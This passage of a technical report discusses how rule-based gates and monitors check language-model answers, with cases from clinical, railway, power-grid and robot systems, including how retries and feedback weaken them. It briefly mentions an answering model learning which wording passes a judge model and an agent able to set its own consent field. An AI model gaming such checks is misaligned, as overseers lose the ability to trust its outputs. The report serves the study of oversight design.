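The people who write a gate's rules cannot foresee every answer. They may have no rule for a hazard, or their rule may use vague terms, require data that are missing, or rely on a number that is in doubt. Making a threshold stricter does not fix any of these gaps, and each needs a different remedy.

### Four kinds of gap

A gate misses hazards that its rules do not cover, unless it withholds every answer that no rule has cleared. The Duke sentinel released advice that missed an acute neurological condition because none of its rules covered the kind of reasoning involved.

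Vague terms in a rule can cause both missed errors and false rejections. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two dates, but it can't decide whether a conflict is "material". If the program only checks that the disclosure mentions a conflict, the gate releases disclosures that nobody has assessed and will miss some errors. If the program treats every trivial conflict as material, the gate produces false rejections.

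A gate cannot apply even a clear rule without the facts the rule refers to. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, describe a rule that lets a software service go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that the service passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. Treating the service as approved risks a missed error, while treating it as unapproved risks a false rejection. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines software agents that share files or send emails without receiving the facts that would reveal a breach, such as a file's sensitivity. Having a judge model reread the same data would not supply those facts.

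The number in a rule can also be uncertain. Suppose the model recommends 50 mg of a drug, and one reference gives a maximum dose of 40 mg while another gives 60 mg. A 60 mg limit produces a missed error if the correct maximum is 40 mg, and a 40 mg limit produces a false rejection if the correct maximum is 60 mg.

A precise threshold may have no data behind it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a system that predicts when heart patients in intensive care will deteriorate. The system raised an alert if the risk score exceeded 0.72, a figure labelled optimal in the software but not derived from data. In a test on past patients, this threshold caught 4.3% of the five-minute periods that preceded a deterioration, while a threshold of 0.153, calculated from the data, caught 35.2%.

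### Choosing a default

When the rules do not settle whether an answer is allowed, the gate still has to return Go or NoGo. It can let the answer through unless a rule forbids it (*default release*), or block it unless the rules show it is permitted (*default withholding*). The designer can also record "unknown" as a separate result and decide how to handle it.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes default release in benchmarks for customer-service agents. Some booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable reservation. Compliance then depends entirely on the model applying every relevant rule before it acts.

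*When Verification Fails* (2026) defines two standards for checking a claim against evidence. One accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and the other accepts it unless the evidence contradicts it. If a patient's chart supports four statements in an answer but contains nothing about a fifth, the answer gets a NoGo under the first standard and a Go under the second. The models tested in the paper accepted too many claims that combined several conditions, so a judge model may apply a looser standard than the designer intended.

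These standards correspond to two assumptions in logic. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a statement is false if the record doesn't contain it and no rule derives it from the record. Under the *open-world assumption*, such a statement is unknown. A *local* closed-world assumption treats missing statements as false only in fields that someone has declared complete. They give the following results in the deployment example.

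| Assumption | Approval status | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world | Not approved | Deny |
| Open world | Unknown | Ask for the missing information |
| Local closed world, approvals list complete | Not approved | Deny |
| Local closed world, approvals list incomplete | Unknown | Ask for the missing information |

The closed-world assumption differs from default withholding. Under this assumption, a missing entry in a list of approvals leads to NoGo, but if penicillin is missing from a list of allergies, the gate treats the patient as having no such allergy and releases a recommendation for penicillin. To withhold by default in both cases, the designer has to word the requirement as something the record must confirm, such as "a clinician has asked about penicillin allergy and found none".

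Belardinelli and colleagues tested whether models follow a stated assumption. They wrote 320 small scenarios and asked about each one under all three assumptions, keeping the facts the same. In 192 scenarios, the right answer depended on the assumption. The six models answered 71% to nearly 100% of all questions correctly, but they got all three versions right in 18% to 99% of those 192 scenarios. A fixed strategy could score 90% on all questions without getting all three versions right in any of the 192.

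The models had most trouble with the local closed-world assumption, which treats a fact as false if it is missing from a complete field. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave the right answer in only 62% of the cases where this applied. When the models had to choose an action, five of the six asked for more information in 21–46% of the cases where the record already justified a denial. In a gate, this would mostly create unnecessary work. Two of the models also sometimes treated incomplete fields as complete, which is more dangerous when the missing fact is an allergy. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, so language models can do this task, but a few lines of code would apply the assumption the same way every time.

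### "Unknown" as a separate result

The French company CLEARSY uses a third result, besides pass and fail, when it checks data for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises train speeds. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports a test of 42 rules on a data set with planted errors. The data passed 28 rules and failed 7, and every failure matched a planted error. The other 7 rules returned "NONE" because the data contained nothing for them to check. For example, a track layout without loops can't be tested against a maximum loop length. Counting "NONE" as a pass would have raised the passes from 28 to 35 without any more checking.

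A gate on answers also has to distinguish a rule that does not apply from one that applies but lacks data. A dose check doesn't apply to an answer that recommends no drug. If the answer recommends a dose by body weight and the patient's weight is missing, the check applies, and its result should be "unknown". The gate can then return NoGo and request the weight, which is more useful than prompting the model to try again.

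Missing data don't always prevent a decision. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, used the Alvarado score, a clinical score for suspected appendicitis with eight inputs, to check a model's diagnoses of fictional patients. If an input is missing, the program calculates the lowest and highest possible scores. One patient's range was 3 to 8, which was too wide to support the model's confident diagnosis. Another's was 7 to 9, and even the lowest score indicated high risk, so the missing blood count made no difference. Yin tried this on only a small set of cases, but the method is simple arithmetic.

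The same method works for an uncertain limit. If one reference gives a limit of 40 mg and another gives 60 mg, a dose of 30 mg passes both and a dose of 70 mg fails both. Only doses between the two limits need a default or a person's judgement.

### Is withholding by default always safer?

The case for default withholding rests on four premises.

1. Withholding an answer causes no harm.
2. Releasing an answer that no rule has cleared can cause harm.
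3. Answers that the rules have cleared are safe.
4. Better rules can later recover the correct answers that the gate now blocks.

If all four were true, a gate that withheld every doubtful answer would be safe, and the loss of useful answers would be temporary.

Premise 1 is false in general. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a withheld answer may contain a warning, a remedy, or information that would reveal a fault in the rules. In the Kenyan clinics, withholding all the advice would have lost 118 improvements. The premise is more plausible when the answer is a command to a machine that can safely stay in its current state.

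Premise 2 is true, but it doesn't settle the matter on its own, because without premise 1 both defaults can cause harm. Suppose 200 answers fall outside the rules, with the same penalties as before (100 for a missed error and 5 for a false rejection).

| Wrong answers among the 200 | Cost of releasing all 200 | Cost of withholding all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 2,000 | 900 |
| 4 (2%) | 400 | 980 |

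As in the cost rule, withholding these answers is better only if more than 4.8% of them are wrong. The operator needs to measure this share separately, because the model may make errors more often in unusual cases than it does overall.

Premise 3 wrongly equates compliance with safety. Amer and colleagues stress that even enforcing a rule perfectly does not show that the rule captures what is safe. An answer can contain only permitted doses of permitted drugs and still recommend the wrong drug. Default withholding does not prevent this, because the answer has passed every rule.

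Amer and colleagues offer a mathematical proof against premise 4. They consider a model that could produce any finite text and a program that must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. Such a program would itself be an algorithm that decides, for every text, whether the policy forbids it, so it can exist only if such an algorithm is possible. One is possible for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on computer code that would do something harmful when run, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every possible program. Any gate that blocks all such code must therefore also block infinitely many harmless programs.

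The proof has little bearing on many practical gates because it doesn't apply to answers of limited length and doesn't estimate how often mistakes occur. A gate could perfectly enforce a fixed list of drugs and dose limits. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can observe and stop every action. Premise 4 doesn't hold in every case, but better rules can still recover many correct answers.

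Withholding is a good default when a missed error is far worse than a false rejection, the rules cover most correct answers, and waiting is safe. A gate may meet these conditions for drug doses but not for warnings, so the designer can set a different default for each type of answer.

### A grounding check that blocked correct text

MedROAD V3 shows how withholding answers by default can fail in a simple check. When a patient's risk is high enough, a Claude model receives the risk score and the main factors behind it and writes a three-sentence explanation for the clinician. A program extracts the numbers from the explanation and calculates the share that match the values supplied to the model. If the share is below 0.90, the clinician instead sees a fixed template filled in with the patient's data. Separate rules reject text with the wrong number of sentences or with demographic descriptions.

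The check treats any number that is not on its list of values as invented, which is a closed-world assumption. But the list was incomplete, and Boulanger found four defects.

| Correct text | Why the program objected |
|---|---|
| The alert threshold of 0.72 | The threshold was in the model's instructions but not on the list |
| The case reference pt-c5ec64213962 | The program read its digits as clinical values, such as 642 and 139 |
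| "within the next 12 h" | The forecast period was not on the list |
| "white blood cell count" | The rule against demographic descriptions matched the word "white" |

The first two defects appeared in a worked example with invented patient data. The model's explanation was accurate but scored only 0.33, mainly because it repeated the case reference. The template scored 0.75 because it quoted the alert threshold. The original check would have rejected both texts, even though no language model had written the template.

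After correcting these defects, Boulanger ran the checks on 180 explanations based on data from real patients. They rejected seven, all wrongly. Four mentioned the white blood cell count and three gave the forecast period. The false-rejection rate was at least 3.9%. Nobody had labelled the 173 accepted explanations, so the miss rate is unknown, and Boulanger does not present the checks as a proven safety mechanism.

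The grounding check also has no rule for errors of meaning. In the worked example, a trend in blood pressure had lowered the patient's estimated risk, but the template named it as a main reason for the high risk. The corrected check gives the template's text a perfect score because all its numbers match. The model's own explanation had named the right factors, so falsely rejecting it would have replaced a good text with a misleading one.

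### Rules that decide too much

A controller tested on policy questions shows what can happen when coded rules override a model in cases the rules do not settle. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) gave a small Gemma model 600 synthetic tasks based on eleven short policy texts, on subjects such as data protection and cloud purchasing. The correct decision was always "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". The researchers then added a rule-based controller that could replace the model's decision. The controller depends on the same kind of rule as a Go/NoGo gate, but it changes decisions instead of releasing or withholding them.

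The controller changed 401 of the 600 decisions. It corrected 181 wrong ones, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced 83 wrong ones with different wrong ones. The net gain of 44 correct decisions raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, but the effect varied greatly between the four types of task.

| Task (150 of each) | Accuracy without controller | Accuracy with controller | Change in points |
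|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% | −8.7 |
| Compliance checks | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% | −23.3 |
| Conflict detection | 40.7% | 100% | +59.3 |

The gain on conflict detection is weak evidence that the controller recognises conflicts. The correct decision in all 150 of these tasks was "needs review", so a program that always returned "needs review" would also have scored 100%. On the other 450 tasks, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. The changes on policy questions and compliance checks could be due to chance, but the loss on risk classification is too large for that.

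Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also studied errors on these 600 tasks while designing the controller, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new tasks. That makes the loss on risk classification more striking. One expert chose all the correct labels, so some of the 137 "spoiled" decisions may be matters of opinion.

They advise using coded rules for explicit prohibitions, missing mandatory evidence and required escalation, and leaving ambiguous classifications to the model and human reviewers. In a gate, a rule that requires a named document could return NoGo by itself if that document is missing. A coded rule for "high risk" would first need testing on labelled cases, because it can reject many correct answers.

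### Models cannot reliably sort the rules

To follow this advice, someone must decide which requirements code can check. Large organisations have thousands of requirements, so they may want to ask a language model to decide. Rhodes tested this with 832 individual conditions, including some from the EU's AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a working credit agent. Four models classified each condition as either checkable by a fixed procedure or requiring judgement.

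The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA. Some tended to classify matters of judgement as checkable by code, while others tended to make the opposite error. The table shows how often they made each error. The first is the dangerous one, because code then approves something that nobody has assessed. The second mainly adds an unnecessary call to a judge model.

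| Model | Checkable conditions called judgement (regulations) | Judgement called checkable (regulations) | Judgement called checkable (credit agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 54% | 6% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 12% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so an operator can't simply choose a cautious model. Rhodes thinks the agent's rules mislead models because they look like database checks. One rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only show that the agent claimed to have consent.

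These four models are old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse. It classified 41% of the judgement conditions in the regulations as checkable, and 92% of those in the credit agent's rules. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulations and only 24 of the credit agent's conditions were matters of judgement. On 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted independently, the models' classifications again often differed.

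More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but when the models went from disagreeing to agreeing, the label they agreed on was right only 58% of the time. Always answering "checkable" would have been right for 75% of the same conditions.

Requiring all four models to agree works better when they make different errors. When all four called a regulatory condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time. That rate was 83% for the credit agent, where the models tended to make the same error.

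Rhodes then tested the checks themselves. A model writes a check for each condition, and a program accepts the check only if it uses data that the agent can't write, responds when those data change, and gives the same result when the record is reworded. For the credit agent, this procedure accepted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. Unanimous agreement had accepted 41, 7 of them wrongly. The procedure made fewer dangerous errors, but mostly because it accepted fewer conditions. A check can also pass these tests yet cover only part of its rule.

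Rhodes studies systems that have to sort new conditions while they run. Most gates have a fixed set of rules, so people can sort the rules once, before use. A model can suggest which requirements to code, but a specialist should decide, especially when a requirement's wording looks mechanical.

### Why a new threshold cannot replace a missing rule

If a doubt score doesn't measure a hazard, no threshold can separate the answers that involve it from correct ones, as with confidently wrong answers. Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong answers in the earlier example involve such a hazard, and that their doubt scores are spread just like those of the 900 correct answers. To catch 27 of the 30, the threshold would have to reject 90% of the correct answers, or 810. A new rule that caught the same 27 errors and rejected 3% of the correct answers would block only 27 correct answers.

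The same problem appears in the grounding check. An explanation with three numbers, one of them the unlisted 12-hour forecast period, scores 0.67. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.66 would release it, but also an explanation with two correct numbers and one invented laboratory value. Adding the forecast period to the list fixes the problem without releasing the invented value. No threshold can stop the template's misleading sentence, because it already has the highest possible score.

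More testing of the same kind doesn't reveal omissions that the test isn't designed to find. Yin describes a mathematics problem with two solutions, 0 and 2, for which the model gave only 2. A program substituted 2 into the problem and confirmed that it was correct. A more precise check would have given the same result, because the program didn't look for other solutions. A program that found all the solutions and compared them with the answer would have caught the omission. In medicine, the equivalent is a rule that starts from the patient's urgent problems and requires the answer to address each one.

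### Measuring rule coverage

To find missing rules, the operator needs a list of requirements that is independent of the gate. *Rule coverage* is the share of requirements on that list that the gate has a rule for. Lecomte and Germain built such a list from four ETCS specifications and sorted its 147 rules by what a program would need to check them.

| Type of rule | Number | Can the track data alone decide it? |
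|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of messages to trains | 45 | No, a program must first fully decode the messages |
| Behaviour of equipment on the train | 30 | No, this needs a simulation of the equipment |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, the procedures are outside the data |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, the encoding hardware and separate tests cover these |

The team had written 22 of the 43 rules that can be checked with the track data. This covered 51% of the checkable rules but only 15% of the 147 rules on the list. The system also contained 60 engineering and consistency rules from outside the list. Counting all 82 rules would have put coverage of the list at 56%, almost four times the true figure.

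A requirement without a rule may still be protected in another way, as the encoding rules show. The operator should record what protects it, and a requirement with no protection needs a person's attention. Lecomte and Germain note that the rules can't catch a type of error that none of them covers, even if a language model makes that error often.

Rule coverage has limits as a measure. It gives a minor formatting rule the same weight as a speed limit, and it leaves out hazards that are not on the list. It also counts badly written rules as coverage. At CLEARSY, where a Claude model drafted the rules, an engineer must check each one against the specification and reject any that are too broad or too narrow. That review was still under way, so there are no figures yet for how many drafts were wrong. A list is also written for one setting, and Misra and colleagues do not claim that ADMITBench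 works beyond the two plant profiles they wrote.

Reviewing samples can reveal gaps that aren't on the list. Reviewers can find rules that are too broad by reading rejected answers, and Boulanger found two defects by reading only seven. To find missing rules, they have to read many more answers, this time from those the gate released. If a certain type of error occurs in one released answer in 200, a reviewer has to read about 600 at random for a 95% chance of seeing it. Reading more answers from rare patient groups or new tasks may reveal gaps sooner, but the operator then can't use the sample directly to estimate the overall error rate.

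Incidents are another source of rules. In 2019, a high-speed train near La Milesse in France went through a set of points at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. The accident investigators recommended using verification, testing and formal proof when assessing the validation of ETCS data. After such an event, engineers can write a rule for the general type of error and add the case to a permanent set of tests. Boulanger did this for the first two false rejections, so a later change to the program can't bring them back unnoticed.

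A rule written after an incident can be so narrow that it stops only an exact repeat, or so broad that it blocks many correct answers. Running the new rule on past answers before use shows how many correct ones it would have rejected. The cost rule then shows whether the errors the new rule prevents are worth those false rejections.

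## What happens after a NoGo

When a gate withholds an answer, it prevents the harm a wrong answer could have caused, but the problem that prompted the question remains. Whether a NoGo is safe therefore depends on how well the fallback handles that problem.

### Safe states and false trips

Engineers design a chemical plant's fallback in advance. If reactor pressure exceeds a limit, a safety system separate from the ordinary controls shuts the plant down, for example by closing the feed valves and starting emergency cooling. This shutdown, called a trip, brings the plant to a defined state in which it can safely remain.

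A false trip is a shutdown without a real hazard. It interrupts production, and restarting a plant can be dangerous, so engineers count false trips and set a maximum rate for them. One common design uses three sensors and trips the plant only if at least two signal a hazard. Suppose each sensor independently has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm and a 2% chance of missing a real hazard.

| The plant trips if | Chance of a false trip | Chance of a missed hazard |
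|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor objects | 2% | 2% |
| Any of three sensors objects | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three sensors object | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Voting reduces both kinds of mistake here because each sensor is reliable. The earlier rules each catch only 40% of wrong answers, so requiring two of three to flag an answer would catch 35%, fewer than a single rule catches.

A NoGo blocks the model's advice but, unlike a reactor trip, does not shut anything down. If a reactor loses its cooling and the gate blocks the model's recommendation, the reactor keeps heating up until an operator or the separate safety system acts. A patient having a stroke has no equivalent of a shutdown. In a power grid, protective equipment can disconnect an overloaded line, but the power then flows through other lines and may overload them too. In these cases a false rejection can do far more harm than a delay,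 which changes the cut-off in the cost rule.

### A simpler controller takes over

The Simplex architecture lets control engineers use a controller they can't fully verify by pairing it with a simpler, verified controller and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all the safety limits, and recoverable if the simpler controller can keep the system within those limits from that state onward.

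Suppose an unverified controller drives a vehicle towards a wall at 20 m/s, and the simple controller can brake at 5 m/s². The vehicle needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. At 30 m from the wall, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the decision module checks every half second, the vehicle covers 10 m between checks at constant speed. The module therefore has to switch to the simple controller if the wall is less than 50 m away at a check.

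The simple controller may perform worse than the one it replaces. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that hands control back once the system is safe and stable. Some fallbacks are a single action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by using a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its fallback.

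In a gated system, the language model corresponds to the unverified controller, the gate to the decision module, and the fallback to the simple controller. The main difference is that advisory systems often have no verified fallback. Telling a patient to consult a doctor does not provide a treatment plan, and the template that replaced rejected explanations in MedROAD V3 gave a misleading reason for a patient's risk. Handing the case to a specialist also fails if the specialist takes 30 minutes to respond and the patient needs treatment within 20.

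An unverified fallback can still be useful if a program checks what it does. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace prior proof that the backup controller is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands. A gate could likewise apply its rules to the fallback's text before showing it, but this would catch only the errors those rules cover.

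Simplex also fails if the fallback stops working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee requires the simple controller and the decision module to run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one removes the protection. A hospital has a similar weakness if its gate and the paging system for the on-call pharmacist run on the same server.

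### Repairing a system that is already unsafe

Simplex is meant to keep a safe system safe, but a power grid with overloaded lines is already outside its limits, and repairing it may take several steps. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested which gates allow a language model to complete such repairs in a simulated grid.

The model proposes an action, and a program tries it on a copy of the simulation before deciding whether to apply it. If the program rejects the action, the model can propose another, up to a total of three in each of eight steps. The main comparison covered three scenarios, each run seven times.

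| The gate admits an action if | Completed repairs |
|---|---|
| It ends every overload | 0 of 21 |
| The total overload grows by no more than 5% | 9 of 21 |
| It overloads no new line | 20 of 21 |
| It overloads no new line and makes no existing overload more than about 5% worse | 21 of 21 |
| No gate: every action goes ahead | 1 of 21 |

The strictest gate failed because each repair needed more than one action. Suppose lines A and B are overloaded and each needs its own correction. Correcting one leaves the other overloaded, so the gate rejects whichever correction the model proposes first. The grid stays in its original unsafe state however many proposals the model makes.

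A limit on the total overload allows intermediate steps, but it also allows harmful trades, in which one line's overload falls while another's rises. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two overloads of 10 that become 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, so the gate admits the action even though one overload has almost doubled. This also ends the search for a better action in that step. In one scenario, repairs under this gate got stuck in a state from which a reference controller could still clear every overload. Relaxing the limit further did not help, because the gate then admitted more of these trades.

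The difference is smaller on the full set of 24 multi-step scenarios, each run five times. Of the 120 repairs, 96 were completed under the gate on the total, all 120 under the per-line gate, and none under the strictest gate. Multi-step repairs were also uncommon among the 600 scenarios the researchers generated. Another 153 scenarios needed only one action, which even the strictest gate could allow.

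The successful gate only requires that no step make anything much worse, so an action that changes nothing also passes. The 5% tolerance applies at every step, so an overload could grow by about 48% over eight steps. The protection also depends on the simulation matching the real grid, which it did exactly in these tests.

A clinical gate can't simply copy this rule. Surgery often makes a patient worse before it makes them better, so a gate that rejected every temporary deterioration would block it. In the grid simulation, Zhou and colleagues examined 689 repairable states that had both voltage and overload problems, and found an acceptable order of steps for all of them. Such an order may not exist for a patient. A clinical gate would often have to evaluate the whole treatment plan, without an exact simulation of the patient to test the plan on.

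### Letting the model try again

Retries did little harm in the simulated grid because the gate could calculate exactly what each proposal would do. Most gates make mistakes, so every retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

Retrying after a NoGo has the same effect as a more lenient threshold. Suppose a model answers 900 questions correctly every time and 100 wrongly every time, and the gate misjudges one answer in ten, independently on each attempt. With one attempt per question, the gate releases 10 wrong answers and blocks 90 correct ones. With up to three attempts, it releases 27 wrong answers and blocks 1 correct one. Under the earlier penalties of 100 for a missed error and 5 for a false rejection, the total rises from 1,450 to about 2,700.

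Giving the model the reason for the rejection can improve this result. If the model corrects half of its rejected errors at each retry, 63 of the 100 questions it first got wrong end up with a correct answer. But the gate releases about 17 wrong answers, compared with 10 without retries. A retry can't withdraw a wrong answer that the gate has already released, so retries can only add to the number of missed errors. Operators therefore need to measure the miss rate across all attempts, not just for a single one.

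The reason for a NoGo has to be specific enough to act on, such as "the dose exceeds the 40 mg maximum". But when the gate is a judge model, detailed objections may teach the answering model which wording passes, as happened in one of Wahi's systems. The answering model should get no second attempt after some failures, such as the wrong-patient lookups that the Duke sentinel blocks.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system for robots controlled by language models. A program checks each plan and records which step broke which condition. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the task.

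### Asking for missing information

SafeGate can prompt the user for facts that only they know, which a retry can't supply. This part of the system screens the user's command before the robot has a plan, so it checks a request rather than a model's answer. A language model lists the hazards and any missing facts, and coded rules then determine which of three verdicts applies.

| Verdict | Main conditions |
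|---|---|
| Reject | A severe hazard cannot be prevented, as with a command to throw a knife at someone |
| Defer | A critical fact is missing, or the system has no safety template for a hazard |
| Authorise | None of the conditions for rejecting or deferring applies |

If a user tells the robot to bring a bottle to someone in the bedroom, SafeGate can prompt the user to say what the bottle contains. If there is no template for a hazard, SafeGate prompts the user to create one. This fills a gap in the rules, but the user who writes the new safety rule may have no safety training.

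In a test with 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 93% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. It deferred on 21 commands. SELP and RoboGuard, which could only accept or refuse, authorised 16 and 15 of those 21. Forcing a system to either accept or refuse can therefore lead it to accept unclear commands. But not all of these acceptances were mistakes, because about four of the 21 commands were safe.

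Adding "defer" as a third verdict doesn't ensure that the system asks at the right time. SafeGate deferred on only 28% of the ambiguous commands. GPT-4o, choosing between the same three verdicts without SafeGate's rules, deferred on 91% of the ambiguous commands, but also on 48% of the safe ones.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) calculates when a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The operator first sets a penalty for each action in each situation. An instruction is infeasible if the robot cannot carry it out, for example because an object is missing.

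| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate estimates the probability of each situation and selects the action with the lowest average penalty. Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. The average penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for executing it, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, so the gate selects asking.

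If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the gate executes it when the chance that it is unsafe is below 5.3%, asks when the chance is between 5.3% and 60%, and refuses above 60%. With the same penalties but no option to ask, the best cut-off between executing and refusing is 16.7%. Asking therefore replaces the riskiest executions as well as many refusals.

A Go/NoGo gate can do the same with two verdicts if it responds to a NoGo by asking for the missing fact, but the designer has to set the threshold for that fallback. A gate that kept the 16.7% cut-off would release risky answers even when asking would be the better choice.

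Asking a question is worthwhile only if the reply is expected to improve the decision enough to justify the delay and effort of asking. A question about a patient's weight may be worth asking if a nurse can check it in a minute, but not if nobody can weigh the patient in time or if the reply would not change the decision.

Derner tested CATWAY on written instructions with three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six configurations. On the household test instructions, it executed 72% of the clear ones and asked questions about 29% of all instructions. When Derner simply asked the models to choose an action, they executed 92% of the clear instructions and asked questions about 23% of all instructions.

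CATWAY's average penalty per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for the simple prompt. Most of the reduction came from penalties for things other than unsafe executions, such as executing ambiguous or infeasible instructions. Almost none came from preventing unsafe executions, because the simple prompt led to only one unsafe execution in 852 decisions on unsafe instructions. CATWAY also needs 11 model responses per decision instead of one, and its penalties reflect Derner's preferences rather than measured harm.

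Asking the user a question can become a weak point if the gate treats any "yes" as permission. Derner included a scripted user who answered questions about unsafe instructions by telling the robot to go ahead. CATWAY still executed none of these instructions. A simpler version that needs only two model responses executed one after the user confirmed it.

### Warnings that people override

A system can show a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. This is a Go as defined here, because the user can act on the answer. Whether this is safe depends on how people respond to warnings.

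Hospitals have long used drug alerts, which warn doctors about their prescriptions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92%) in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes alert fatigue, in which false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

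Doctors who override a warning may still act on it. In Medina, the reasons doctors gave most often were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%), but these reasons don't show whether the monitoring took place. Doctors may also accept an alert without completing the action. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that when doctors placed the default order from a blood-pressure alert, they signed it only about a third of the time.

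Alerts based on a patient's own data can do better. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) warning that a patient's genes might affect how their body handles certain painkillers. Nearly all the overrides, 845 of 882, involved patients who had taken such a drug before. Doctors accepted 96% of the other alerts. This pattern suggests that the doctors were using information about the patient, although previous use does not prove that the drug is safe.

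The value of a warning therefore depends on whether users can tell true warnings from false ones. The next table uses the gate introduced at the start, which flags 90 of 100 wrong answers and 90 of 900 correct ones. Each missed error again counts as a loss of 100, and each false rejection as a loss of 5.

| After the gate flags an answer | Wrong answers used | Correct answers lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
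| The system withholds it | 10 | 90 | 1,450 |
| The system shows a warning, and users override 90% of all warnings | 91 | 9 | 9,145 |
| The system shows a warning, and users override 20% of true and 95% of false warnings | 28 | about 5 | about 2,820 |

If users habitually override the warning, it is little better than having no gate, which costs 10,000. Even discerning users do worse with a warning than with a NoGo at these costs. The warning is better for them only if a missed error is less than about 4.8 times as bad as a false rejection.

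Evidence on real alerts is more favourable than the override rates alone suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. But better prescribing may not improve patients' health, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction alerts on patient outcomes as unproven.

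### Blocks that people cannot easily override

A stricter system can make the user contact someone before continuing. Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of such a block with nearly 2,000 clinicians. The block applied when they ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. The desired response was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This followed 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% in the control group, which had the existing pharmacist intervention.

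The hospital's review board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. The two groups together had 342 alerts, so there was more than one delay per 100 alerts. The block changed prescribing far more than the usual procedure did, but its fallback was too slow for patients who needed the drugs immediately. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable use was blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

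A block does less harm when waiting is safe. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system that blocked duplicate laboratory tests unless the doctor phoned the laboratory. Doctors overrode only 3% of the blocks, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. This figure leaves out the doctors' time on the phone. The low override rate doesn't show that the other 97% of blocks were right, because some doctors may have given up a useful test to avoid the call.

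### Sound advice that clinicians did not follow

People may also reject good advice. The randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya provides evidence of this, although no gate checked its model. The model automatically reviewed clinicians' notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

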